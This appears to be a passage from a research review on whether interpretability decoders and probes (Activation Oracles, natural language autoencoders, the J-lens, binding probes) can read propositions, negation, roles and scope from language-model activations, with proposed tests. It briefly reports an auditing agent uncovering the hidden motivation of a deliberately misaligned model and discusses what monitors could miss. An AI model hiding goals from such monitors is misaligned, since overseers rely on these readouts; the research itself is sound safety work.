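In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the method from *LatentQA* on questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared the decoder with the same model given only the input text and the question. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder, each was right 64 percent of the time on average. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text-only model was right 68 percent of the time and the decoder 61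 percent. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a decoder has read anything beyond the input.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This model again answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, although it did worse than the decoder on the questions about athletes. The activations evidently contain enough of the input that reconstructing it can explain much of the decoder's success. In another experiment, where the decoder and the target model had learned different facts, the decoder's descriptions often reflected its own knowledge instead of the target's.

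Activation Oracles may be especially prone to reconstructing text, because about 300,000 of their training examples require them to predict the tokens that came before. The results on secret words are the best reply to this objection, since the word is nowhere in the input. Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of a test by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, in which the target model is fine-tuned on arbitrary facts about 100 invented people. When the target's prompt contained only a person's name, the oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14 percent of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered 35 percent. The open models scored about 5 percent when used as decoders without oracle training. So the oracles can recover information that isn't in the text, though not reliably.

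*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) offers another reply, a test that gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different earlier contexts and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. An improved oracle did much better on this test, so its answers depend on more than which tokens the activations came from. But an oracle could also pass by reconstructing the earlier text from the activations.

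None of these replies is enough for a propositional readout. If a decoder returns "Greg is not a nurse" for a text that contains those words, it may have recovered the sentence and interpreted "not" itself. It would then give the same answer even if the target model had ignored the negation, which is the kind of error a monitor should detect. The secret-word results show that a decoder can go beyond the text when it has to, but they do not show that it does so when the text already supplies an answer.

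### Generic answers and unreliable confidence

Some answers are too vague to distinguish between statements with different meanings. For example, "This text is about a person's job" fits "Greg is a nurse", "Greg is not a nurse" and "Greg might be a nurse" equally well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites earlier work by Jakkli and colleagues, who found that about half of the Qwen3 oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

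Torrielli and colleagues studied how to tell which of an oracle's answers to trust. They tested four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word task. The oracles were right in 17 to 65 percent of cases. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful indication of whether its answer was right. In one pair of examples, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave a confidence of 100 percent for both a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers instead sampled 20 answers for each example and measured how often the most common one appeared, the scores were 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

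This agreement score was the best calibrated for free text. Computing the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible secret words and picking the most probable separated right answers from wrong ones even better. It also made the oracles more accurate, in some cases more than doubling the share of right answers. But it requires a list of possible answers, so it gives up the open vocabulary. That would be a serious loss for names and relations. It might not matter much for operators, because a readout could supply a short list such as "affirmed", "denied" and "possible" and leave only the content open.

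An oracle's accuracy also depends on the layer and the wording of the question. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right in 41 percent of cases with activations from three quarters of the way through the target, but in only 6 percent with activations from the middle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, asking whether Greg is a nurse gives the oracle a plausible proposition to confirm before it uses the activation.

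### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder avoids such cues because nobody asks it anything specific. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair together to minimise the expected squared error:

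$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. To keep the texts readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and released autoencoders for open models.

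The trained autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered this figure only slightly, so the two models do not seem to communicate through a hidden code. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an auditing agent using these autoencoders, without access to the training data, found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. With other interpretability tools, the agent succeeded in less than 3 percent.

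The training objective may do little to ensure that descriptions get operators such as "not" and "might" right. Suppose one component of the activation is $+a$ for affirmed propositions and $-a$ for denied ones, the two are equally common, and this component accounts for 1 percent of the variance. If a description omits the polarity, the reconstructor's best estimate of the component is zero. The squared error is then $a^2$, which lowers the explained variance by 1 percentage point. If the description gives the wrong polarity and the reconstructor uses it, the squared error is $(2a)^2$, which lowers the explained variance by 4 points. Autoencoders that leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained could make either mistake every time and still score well. How much variance "not" or "might" accounts for in these models is unknown.

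Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often include false claims about the input, and that training did not make this less common. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description included a particular chronicle that does not appear in the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description made the reconstruction worse than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The lower accuracy of specific claims is a problem for a propositional readout, which has to recover claims like WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and not just themes like "the text is about hospital staff".

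The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The descriptions mentioned that even numbers earn a reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation at a single token. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than adding a random vector did.

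Since the edit contains no particular number, it must have affected something that the model uses to choose its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface. The edit also replaced one concept with another, so it didn't test structure. "Even numbers are not rewarded" would have tested an operator, and swapping "even" and "odd" in a sentence about both would have tested binding.

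Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also address the reconstruction objection by noting that a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer, so the verbalizer cannot copy those texts in full. But the descriptions sometimes quote the input, and a short text about Greg and Laura would fit in full. The computation required is another obstacle to monitoring, because the verbalizer writes several hundred tokens for each activation.

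### The J-lens: one direction for each word

The J-lens is much cheaper. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derived it from the target itself, without training a decoder. They measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and averaged over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, which gives a direction $v_w$ for each word or word fragment $w$ in the model's vocabulary:

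$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \geq t}, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

The model uses the vector $u_w$ to score $w$ as its next output. An activation with a large component along $v_w$ therefore tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce $w$ now or later. The J-lens ranks all words by this component and returns the top ones.

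At any one token, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space, or workspace, for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the vectors for particular concepts, but it largely determined what the model reported. For example, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part of one item's vector with that of another, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the rest of the vector.

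The output is a list of active concepts. *Spider*, *legs* and *eight* may all be on it, but the list doesn't show how they are related, which Gurnee and colleagues name as a limitation. One of their experiments suggests that operators are a problem as well. They told a model to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept often appeared on the list. When they told the model to ignore the concept, it appeared less often, but still more often than when they didn't mention it, so a reader who sees *orange* on the list can't tell which instruction the model received.

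In the second, the model read a passage set in the past. The readout included *past* when a question before the passage asked when the events took place, but never when the model only had to continue the passage, even though it continued in the right tense. The J-lens can therefore miss an operator that the model processes correctly.

### Swapping agent and patient

"The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would give much the same list of concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the J-space distinguishes such pairs in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The paper describes only the last of these models as instruction-tuned.

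Each set of sentences varies a person's role separately from their position in the sentence. After each sentence, the model completes the answer to "Who treated someone?" The last column gives $L$, the logarithm of how many times more probable "doctor" is than "lawyer".

| Sentence | Doctor's role | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 8.37 |
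| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The main data consisted of 600 such sets, with three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four groups of constructions. Dawlah and colleagues read the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the network. They split it into its J-space part, built from 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder. As a control, they projected the whole activation onto 16 random directions. They then used linear probes to classify one person's role, with a chance accuracy of 50 percent.

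| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The gap remained with more flexible probes and at other layers. The random control isn't a perfect match, because the 16 J-lens directions can change between sentences while the random ones stay the same. Still, nearly all the information the probes used is outside the J-space part.

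The high scores in the first row are weaker evidence for a general role code than they look, because each pair of people has only 16 sentence patterns, which a probe could learn individually. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on a pair of people left out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28 percent for the whole activation. One likely reason is that a probe's input at that token does not specify which of the two new people to classify. At the person's own name, where this problem does not arise, accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64 percent for the whole activation and 51 to 52 percent for the J-space part. Earlier work on role encoding in sentence representations also found poor transfer, in that case to new constructions.

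The prompt may also have put the J-space at a disadvantage because the question about who treated someone came after the sentence, so the activations within the sentence could not reflect it. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, *past* appeared only when the relevant question came first. Anthropic also reports that Claude could still converse normally without its J-space, and that using correct grammar mostly does not involve it. Working out who treated whom may be just as automatic unless a task requires the answer in words. Repeating the probes with the question first would show whether roles enter the J-space when a task requires them.

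### Steering and removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues looked for a direction that would change the role a model assigns to a person. Their more successful method averaged the gradient of the model's preference for one person's name over the other's. Pushing along the resulting direction in Gemma-3-12B raised that preference by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered it by 0.99, and a random direction had almost no effect.

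A push could do this simply by making the word "doctor" more likely, whatever the sentence says about the doctor. To detect an effect on binding, the researchers measured the gap between the sentences where the doctor is the agent and those where the doctor is the patient. In the table of example sentences, it is

$$\frac{8.75 + 8.37}{2} - \frac{-1.00 - 2.38}{2} = 10.25$$

Adding 1 to all four values leaves the gap unchanged. A push that alters binding should shrink the gap, because a push towards "agent" or "patient" has the most effect where the doctor has the other role. The binding score is the average amount by which the two pushes shrink the gap.

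The three controls, all of equal strength, were a random direction, a direction fitted with scrambled labels, and the direction for a person who isn't in the sentence. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a binding score of −0.18, and the push for an absent person gave −0.22. In the other two models, the scores were also no better than those of the controls. The pushes changed the Gemma models' answers about roles but had no detectable effect on binding.

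This negative result is inconclusive because a check on the method failed. Exchanging the J-lens components for two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should make the second word more probable. In all three models, its probability rose by less than half a percentage point, but the researchers had required a rise of at least 5 points. The edits may therefore have been too weak to affect binding even if the J-space carries it.

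The last experiment removed the ten most active J-lens directions and compared the damage on two tasks, naming the agent and naming the person who matches a professional description. The binding-specific damage is the share of the model's margin lost on the first task minus the share lost on the second. The table gives the results for removal at the person's name.

| Model | Accuracy on roles, before | After | Binding-specific damage | Damage from random directions |
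|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT is the clear exception to the negative results. Its accuracy on the second task stayed at 92 percent. The damage was similar with two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, which computes gradients in a way meant to be more faithful in early layers. Removing directions at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model.

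Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as showing no binding-specific damage, because its accuracy on the second task also fell and the two tasks already differed in difficulty. But its score was almost as high as the larger model's, so the result seems inconclusive. The J-space therefore seems to matter for binding in at least one model, even though a probe can barely read roles from it. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing natural language autoencoders on the same problem, since a free-text description could state who did what to whom.

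### Evidence on operators

Nobody appears to have tested any of these decoders on minimal pairs for negation, quantifiers, tense or modality. The closest evidence comes from the classification tasks for Activation Oracles, and it is indirect:

- **Tense** was part of the training. For "They played soccer yesterday", an oracle could answer from the verb or from "yesterday" without connecting the tense to a particular proposition.
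- **Entailment** was also part of the training. The oracle received activations for "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and had to judge whether "The man is sleeping" is consistent with it. The second sentence was in the question, so the oracle was classifying a supplied proposition, much as a truth probe does.
- **Number** was not part of the training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 84 percent accurate on whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, where chance is 50 percent. But "All nurses are dancing" and "Some nurses are dancing" both have plural subjects, so this test says nothing about quantifiers.

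Modality is especially hard to read from free-text descriptions because decoders also use modal words to express a model's uncertainty. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many words such as "likely" and "suggesting". The instructions for the initial summaries encouraged this by asking Claude to use probabilistic language wherever a model would be uncertain about the next words. If a description reads "Greg might be a nurse", the text may have presented Greg's job as a possibility, or "might" may reflect the target model's uncertainty about what would come next or the verbalizer's uncertainty about what the activation contained.

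## What an open-vocabulary propositional readout would need, and how to test it

Propositional probes build their output from parts that a researcher can test separately, but they depend on fixed lists of names and attributes. Decoders don't need these lists, but they may add an operator such as "not" themselves rather than read it from the activations. An open-vocabulary readout would need parts that can be tested separately and don't depend on fixed lists.

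### Why the readout has to build propositions from parts

Suppose the vocabulary contains 50,000 concepts. A two-place proposition such as Left(Kevin, Peru) uses one concept as the predicate and two as its arguments, so the number of candidates is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

Most of these are nonsense, such as Peru(left, nurse), but excluding them doesn't help much. If only 5,000 of the concepts are relations and the other 45,000 can fill either argument place, about $10^{13}$ candidates remain. A linear probe for Tulu-2-13b has 5,120 weights, so one probe for each of the original $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ candidates would need $6.4 \times 10^{17}$ weights.

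Operators make the problem worse. If any of the 50,000 concepts could also be the believer in "Laura thinks that …", there would be another $6.25 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. Beliefs can also be nested, as in "Greg thinks that Laura thinks that …", so the list of candidates is infinite. Zhang and McCoy make a similar point about single words. Even one concept for each combination of a word and a syntactic slot would require a "hopelessly large" number of concepts.

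A readout that composes propositions from concepts needs 256 million weights for 50,000 concept detectors, and it uses the same binding step for every proposition. Chalmers suggests a design like this, with sparse autoencoders supplying the concepts and binding probes joining them into propositions.

### The procedure

The table applies the steps to "Greg arrived. Laura thinks he is not a nurse."

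| Step | Result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find mentions without a list of names | Greg, Laura, he, nurse | shown for names and noun phrases, but not for pronouns |
| Name concepts from an open lexicon | *arrive*, *nurse* | partly shown |
| Merge repeated mentions | "He" is Greg. | partly shown |
| Bind fillers to roles | Greg is the one who arrived, and *nurse* goes with Greg. | partly shown, with small vocabularies |
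| Attach polarity | The job is denied. | partly shown |
| Attach quantifiers | none in this text | partly shown for the type of quantifier, not tried for the sets it relates |
| Attach time | The arrival is in the past. | partly shown, for whole sentences and simple changes |
| Attach modality | none in this text | partly shown |
| Determine the scope of each operator | "Not" applies to the job and not to Laura's thinking. | not tried |
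| Mark whose view it is | The denial is Laura's. | partly shown |

No published system seems to combine all these steps. Their order is only a suggestion; for example, it may be easier to merge mentions after binding them.

### Finding mentions and naming concepts

A readout can find mentions without a list of names. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, trained a detector with 274,000 parameters on the activations of layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, using texts in which GPT-3.5 had marked the mentions. For a stretch of text from token $i$ to token $j$, the detector computes a matching score from the two activations,

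$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_j)$$

and combines it with information about the tokens in between and at the end.

Across 13 benchmarks, the detector found 93 percent of the labelled mentions. It also returned many unlabelled stretches of text, partly because most benchmarks label only certain types of entity. When GPT-4.1-mini judged samples of the detector's output from two benchmarks, it accepted about 92 percent as entities. Recall was only 42 percent on a benchmark that includes pronouns, which the training texts did not mark. The detector looks for noun phrases, so a readout would need a second detector for verbs such as "left". The readout would also have to treat mentions such as "nurse" in "no nurse" differently from names, because they don't refer to anyone.

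The next step is to name what the detectors find. Sparse autoencoders provide a large lexicon, but it has gaps. Chalmers discusses an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which just under half seemed interpretable. Only just over half of London's boroughs had their own feature. The automatic labels can also mislead. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines a text in which four features are active at "growing". The top two respond to the "-ing" form of "grow", and the label of one of them seems partly wrong.

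Features may also change when a word has a modifier. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features without removing those for *shovel*. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. They measured the share of features that were active at the noun on its own ($t_0$) but inactive after $k$ adjectives ($t_k$):

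$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

Changes in the set of active features did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. Bolik and colleagues conclude that features of real text do not combine like items in a bag, although they did in a toy model with a wide enough autoencoder. A readout could still work despite some of this loss if the feature it uses for *nurse* stays active in "tired nurse". But a former nurse isn't a nurse, so the readout would have to treat "former" as an operator on time.

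In GPT-2, *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one feature for each relation and trains it to respond when a question is about that relation. These features have names, unlike the relation indices of Dai and colleagues, but someone has to list the relations first. A decoder could propose names without such a list, but the readout would have to check them because decoders often make specific claims that are false.

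### Merging repeated mentions

For "Greg arrived. He is a nurse.", the readout should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse), not WorksAs(he, nurse). Feng and colleagues report, based on plots of similarity scores, that mentions of the same entity share binding vectors. The lookup algorithm could therefore group mentions that are similar in the binding subspace, but the plots don't give an error rate.

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) looked for the attention heads that connect mentions in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. The models continued prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely next word. In some heads, "he" attends to "John" and "her" attends to "Mary". Other heads identify "Mary and her sister" as a group, and heads at the end of the prompt use that grouping to predict the pronoun.

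A group could help with "Greg and Laura live in Peru", where the lookup algorithm assigns the country to only one person. But the models form groups partly by similarity. They are less likely to use a plural pronoun for Mary and her bike than for Mary and her sister, and less likely to use one after "with" than after "and". A readout that relied on these heads might therefore miss a fact that a text states about Mary and her bike.

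### Reading a whole graph of relations

The closest work to decoding a full logical form comes from Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B descriptions of ordered variables, objects in a layout, people who help or follow each other, family trees and metro maps. Their probe projects the activation at each entity with a learned matrix $B$ and takes the difference between two entities:

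$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ encodes whether the entities are directly related, and its direction encodes which relation holds. Swapping the entities reverses the direction, so the probe can distinguish "The pilot helps the farmer" from "The farmer helps the pilot", which the propositional probe's symmetric similarity cannot do. The texts randomly alternate between wordings such as "helps" and "is helped by", so the order of the names does not determine the answer.

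The researchers scored the probe on held-out graphs by the rank correlation between the decoded and true structures. In the middle layers, the correlation was about 0.8 for whether two entities are related and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the type of relation. It was near zero in a model with random weights. Rewording the relations lowered the scores modestly, and new entity names lowered them much more. With two more entities in the graph, the score for the type of relation fell by more than half in the texts about people and in the metro maps. Rank correlation doesn't measure how many graphs the probe got completely right.

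Each text ended with a list of its entities, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and the probe read the activations there. This lets a GPT-style model use the whole description at every name. But someone has to list the entities, and the question may prompt the model to work out relations it would not otherwise encode.

The geometry suits some relations better than others. "Greg trained Laura, and Laura trained Kevin" fits because the three people can be placed along a line, each one step from the next. Marriage is symmetric, so no single direction can represent it. The researchers also didn't assign a direction to siblings, because one person can have several siblings who are siblings of each other too. The code has no obvious place for a three-place relation such as "Greg introduced Laura to Kevin".

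*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses probes to decode the depth, distance and adjacency of statements in a graph of reasoning steps. The experimenter supplies the sentence for each statement, so the probes recover links between known propositions but do not find new propositions.

### Attaching operators with their scope

A readout needs to identify which operators are present and what each one applies to. Earlier experiments mostly address whether an operator is present. One way to represent what it applies to is to place the operators in a tree, where each applies to what is below it. In "Laura said that no nurse left", *say* is at the top, "no" is below it, and *leave* is below "no". In "Laura did not say that a nurse left", the negation is above *say*.

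*H-Probes* (2026) suggests how to read such a tree. Its probes decode depth and distance in hierarchical structures from models in the Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. A depth probe trained on operators might show which of two operators is inside the other. However, the existing probes read paths that the models had written out, and it is unclear whether models encode operator nesting in a similar way.

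### Comparing output languages

The readout also needs a language for its output. The main options differ in what they can express:

| Language | Form of "Greg trained Laura in Peru" | Strengths | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | TrainedIn(Greg, Laura, Peru) | exact scope for "not", "every" and "some" | cannot express "most" or put a proposition directly inside "thinks" |
| Event-based logical form | There is a training $e$ by Greg, of Laura, in Peru. | can add details and order events | needs extra operators for "most" and "thinks" |
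| Discourse representation structure | a box that lists Greg, Laura, Peru and $e$, with conditions on them | handles pronouns across sentences and nested scope | needs extensions for "most" and beliefs |
| Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) | a graph with *train* linked to the two people and the place | gives different wordings the same graph | can leave out number and definiteness |
| Plain sentence | Greg trained Laura in Peru. | can express anything that English can | can be ambiguous and is hard to compare automatically |

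Event-based forms go back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who proposed in 1967 that sentences about actions refer to events. Later versions give each role its own condition:

$$\exists e\,(\mathrm{Train}(e) \wedge \mathrm{Agent}(e, \text{Greg}) \wedge \mathrm{Patient}(e, \text{Laura}) \wedge \mathrm{In}(e, \text{Peru}))$$

Dropping the place from "Greg trained Laura in Peru" leaves "Greg trained Laura", which follows from the original. A readout can therefore miss the place and still return something true. Under negation, the same omission can produce a falsehood, because "Greg did not train Laura in Peru" does not imply that he never trained her. Representing each training as a separate event also keeps the roles distinct when Laura is the patient of one training and the agent of another.

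The linguist Hans Kamp introduced discourse representation structures in 1981. A reader builds a box of people, things and events sentence by sentence, and a pronoun refers to something already in the box. Negation opens a smaller box inside it. In "Greg doesn't own a car. It is red.", the car is only in the inner box, so "it" cannot refer to the car.

AMR is closer to current language technology. It represents a sentence as a graph with concepts as nodes and relations as edges (Mansouri, 2025, *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*). But its simplest graph for *dog* can stand for "the dog", "the dogs" or "a dog" (*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, 2025). Basic AMR would therefore lose some of the information that a readout of quantifiers has to recover.

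Plain sentences are the easiest to read. Chalmers discusses a format that David Lewis proposed, in which each entry gives a person's attitude, its strength, the time, and the proposition that a sentence expresses in a given context. The context can settle who "he" is, but "Every nurse visited a clinic" would still have two readings. A practical readout could use event-based forms internally, with added operators for "most" and "thinks", and translate them into sentences for readers.

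### A worked logical form

The sentence "Laura thinks no nurse left Peru before Greg arrived" contains a belief, a quantifier, a negation and two events in order. One can build its logical form from the inside out:

1. Greg's arrival is a past event $e'$.
2. A nurse's departure is an event $e$ with a nurse $x$ as its agent and Peru as its starting point. It comes before $e'$.
3. "No nurse" denies that there is any such $x$ and $e$.
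4. "Laura thinks" puts all of this inside Laura's view.

The result is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Thinks}(\text{Laura},\; \exists e'\,[&\mathrm{Arrive}(e') \wedge \mathrm{Agent}(e', \text{Greg}) \wedge e' < \text{now} \\
&\wedge \neg \exists x\, \exists e\,(\mathrm{Nurse}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Leave}(e) \wedge \mathrm{Agent}(e, x) \\
&\qquad \wedge \mathrm{Source}(e, \text{Peru}) \wedge e < e')])
\end{aligned}$$

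The arrival is outside the negation because Laura doesn't deny it. The formula doesn't specify where Greg arrived because the sentence doesn't either. Most readers would also conclude that Greg really arrived, so a readout could return this as a separate fact.

The formula treats "nurse" as part of what Laura believes, so it is about people she takes to be nurses. The sentence could also be about people who really are nurses, whether or not Laura knows it. A readout should either mark which reading the model represents or leave it unspecified.

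A readout that found every concept and operator but ignored scope could return any of these instead:

| Wrong output | Scope error |
|---|---|
| No nurse left Peru before Greg arrived. | Laura's view appears as a fact. |
| It is not the case that Laura thinks a nurse left Peru before Greg arrived. | The negation applies to the thinking. |
| Laura thinks some nurse did not leave Peru before Greg arrived. | "Some" is outside the negation. |
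| Laura thinks no nurse left Peru, and that Greg arrived. | "Before" no longer limits the denial. |
| Laura thinks a nurse left Peru before now, and that Greg did not arrive. | The negation applies to the arrival. |
| Before Greg arrived, Laura thought no nurse had left Peru. | "Before" applies to the thinking. |

These are different claims. If Laura believes that Kevin, a nurse, left Peru the day after Greg arrived, the original sentence is true but "Laura thinks no nurse left Peru" is false. If she believes that Kevin left the day before Greg arrived and that Alice, another nurse, stayed, the original is false but the version with "some nurse did not" is true. If she has never thought about the matter, the original is false, but it is not the case that she thinks a nurse left.

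### Minimal pairs and new combinations

A test of a readout should check that its output changes when the meaning does and stays the same when only the wording changes:

| Element | Texts that need different outputs | Rewording of the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Greg trained Laura. / Laura trained Greg. | Laura was trained by Greg. |
| Polarity | Greg is a nurse and Laura is not. / Laura is a nurse and Greg is not. | Laura is not a nurse, but Greg is. |
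| Quantifier | Every nurse left. / Some nurse left. | No nurse stayed. |
| Time | Greg moved before he trained Laura. / Greg moved after he trained Laura. | Greg trained Laura after he moved. |
| Modality | Greg might be a nurse. / Greg is a nurse. | Possibly, Greg is a nurse. |
| View | Laura thinks Greg is a nurse. / Greg thinks Laura is a nurse. | In Laura's opinion, Greg is a nurse. |
| Scope | Laura said that no nurse left. / Laura did not say that a nurse left. | Laura said that every nurse stayed. |

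The results should include both the share of correct outputs and how often the underlying score moves in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues found that the scores behind models' own answers almost always moved towards the right answer after "not", but the answers were still wrong about half the time.

An open-vocabulary readout should also work on words that its training texts did not contain. New names, new wordings and larger numbers of entities are worth testing separately, since each affected the polar probe's accuracy differently. Testing new combinations of operators is just as important. With negation, quantifiers, time, modality and views, there are 20 ways to place one kind of operator inside another. A researcher could train the readout on single operators and some of these combinations, then test it on the rest. The order of the operators matters, since "It is possible that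 Greg is not a nurse" is a much weaker claim than "It is not possible that Greg is a nurse".

### Scoring by meaning

Exact match is too strict for logical forms. "No nurse left" and "every nurse stayed" have different formulas but the same meaning, if staying means not leaving. According to *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025), the most common way to compare AMR graphs is to count matching edges. This gives partial credit, but can give far too much.

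Suppose a simple graph of the sentence about Laura's belief has seven concepts, six links between them and one mark for the negation. A readout that misses only the negation gets 13 of these 14 items right and adds nothing false. Its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 13}{14 + 13} = 0.96$$

although it attributes the opposite belief to Laura.

A better test is whether two outputs are true in the same situations. With three people, each of whom is or isn't a nurse and left or stayed, there are $4^3 = 64$ possible situations. "No nurse left" and "every nurse stayed" are true in the same 27 of them, while "some nurse stayed" is true in 37. A single situation where two outputs differ in truth value proves that they are not equivalent. Agreement in small situations doesn't prove equivalence, but an automatic theorem prover can settle simple cases like these.

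Researchers can also test whether the readout's outputs respect entailment, without writing the correct logical form for every text. "Greg is a nurse in Peru" entails "Greg is a nurse", so the output for the first should entail the output for the second. Negation reverses the direction, so the output for "Greg is not a nurse" should entail the output for "Greg is not a nurse in Peru". The readout doesn't have to list every consequence of a text to pass this test.

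In this test, researchers also have to measure how much the readout recovers, because a readout that never returns anything makes no logical mistakes. The readout also shouldn't use rules of its own to enforce consistency, because the model may represent inconsistent facts, and the output should show when it does.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can perform well because it has memorised its training words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as

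$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a concept detector is 97 percent accurate on the real task and 94 percent accurate on the control, its selectivity is only 3 percentage points.

Control tasks are most useful when the words help predict the right label, as they do for naming concepts. They matter less for a polarity probe if the texts affirm and deny each job equally often, because memorising jobs would not help. For binding, a stricter control would give each pair of words a random label. For example, *Greg* and *nurse* might be labelled as bound in every text, and *Greg* and *pilot* in none. A binding probe that learned these labels easily could be memorising pairs.

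Repeating the test on a model with random weights shows whether the result depends on what the trained model learned. Wording floors measure how much a classifier could predict from the text alone. A readout needs all of these comparisons, because doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others.

### Flipping one operator

Suppose a readout finds the denial in "Greg is not a nurse. Laura is a pilot. Every nurse must sign the form." To test whether the model uses it, the experimenter changes only the polarity of Greg's job in the activations, then asks:

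| Question | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|
| Is Greg a nurse? | no | yes |
| Must Greg sign the form? | The text doesn't determine this. | yes |
| Is Laura a pilot? | yes | yes |
| Must every nurse sign the form? | yes | yes |

The question about the form matters because it requires the model to reason from the changed fact. If only the first answer changed, the intervention might have affected how the model reports Greg's job but not what it infers from that job.

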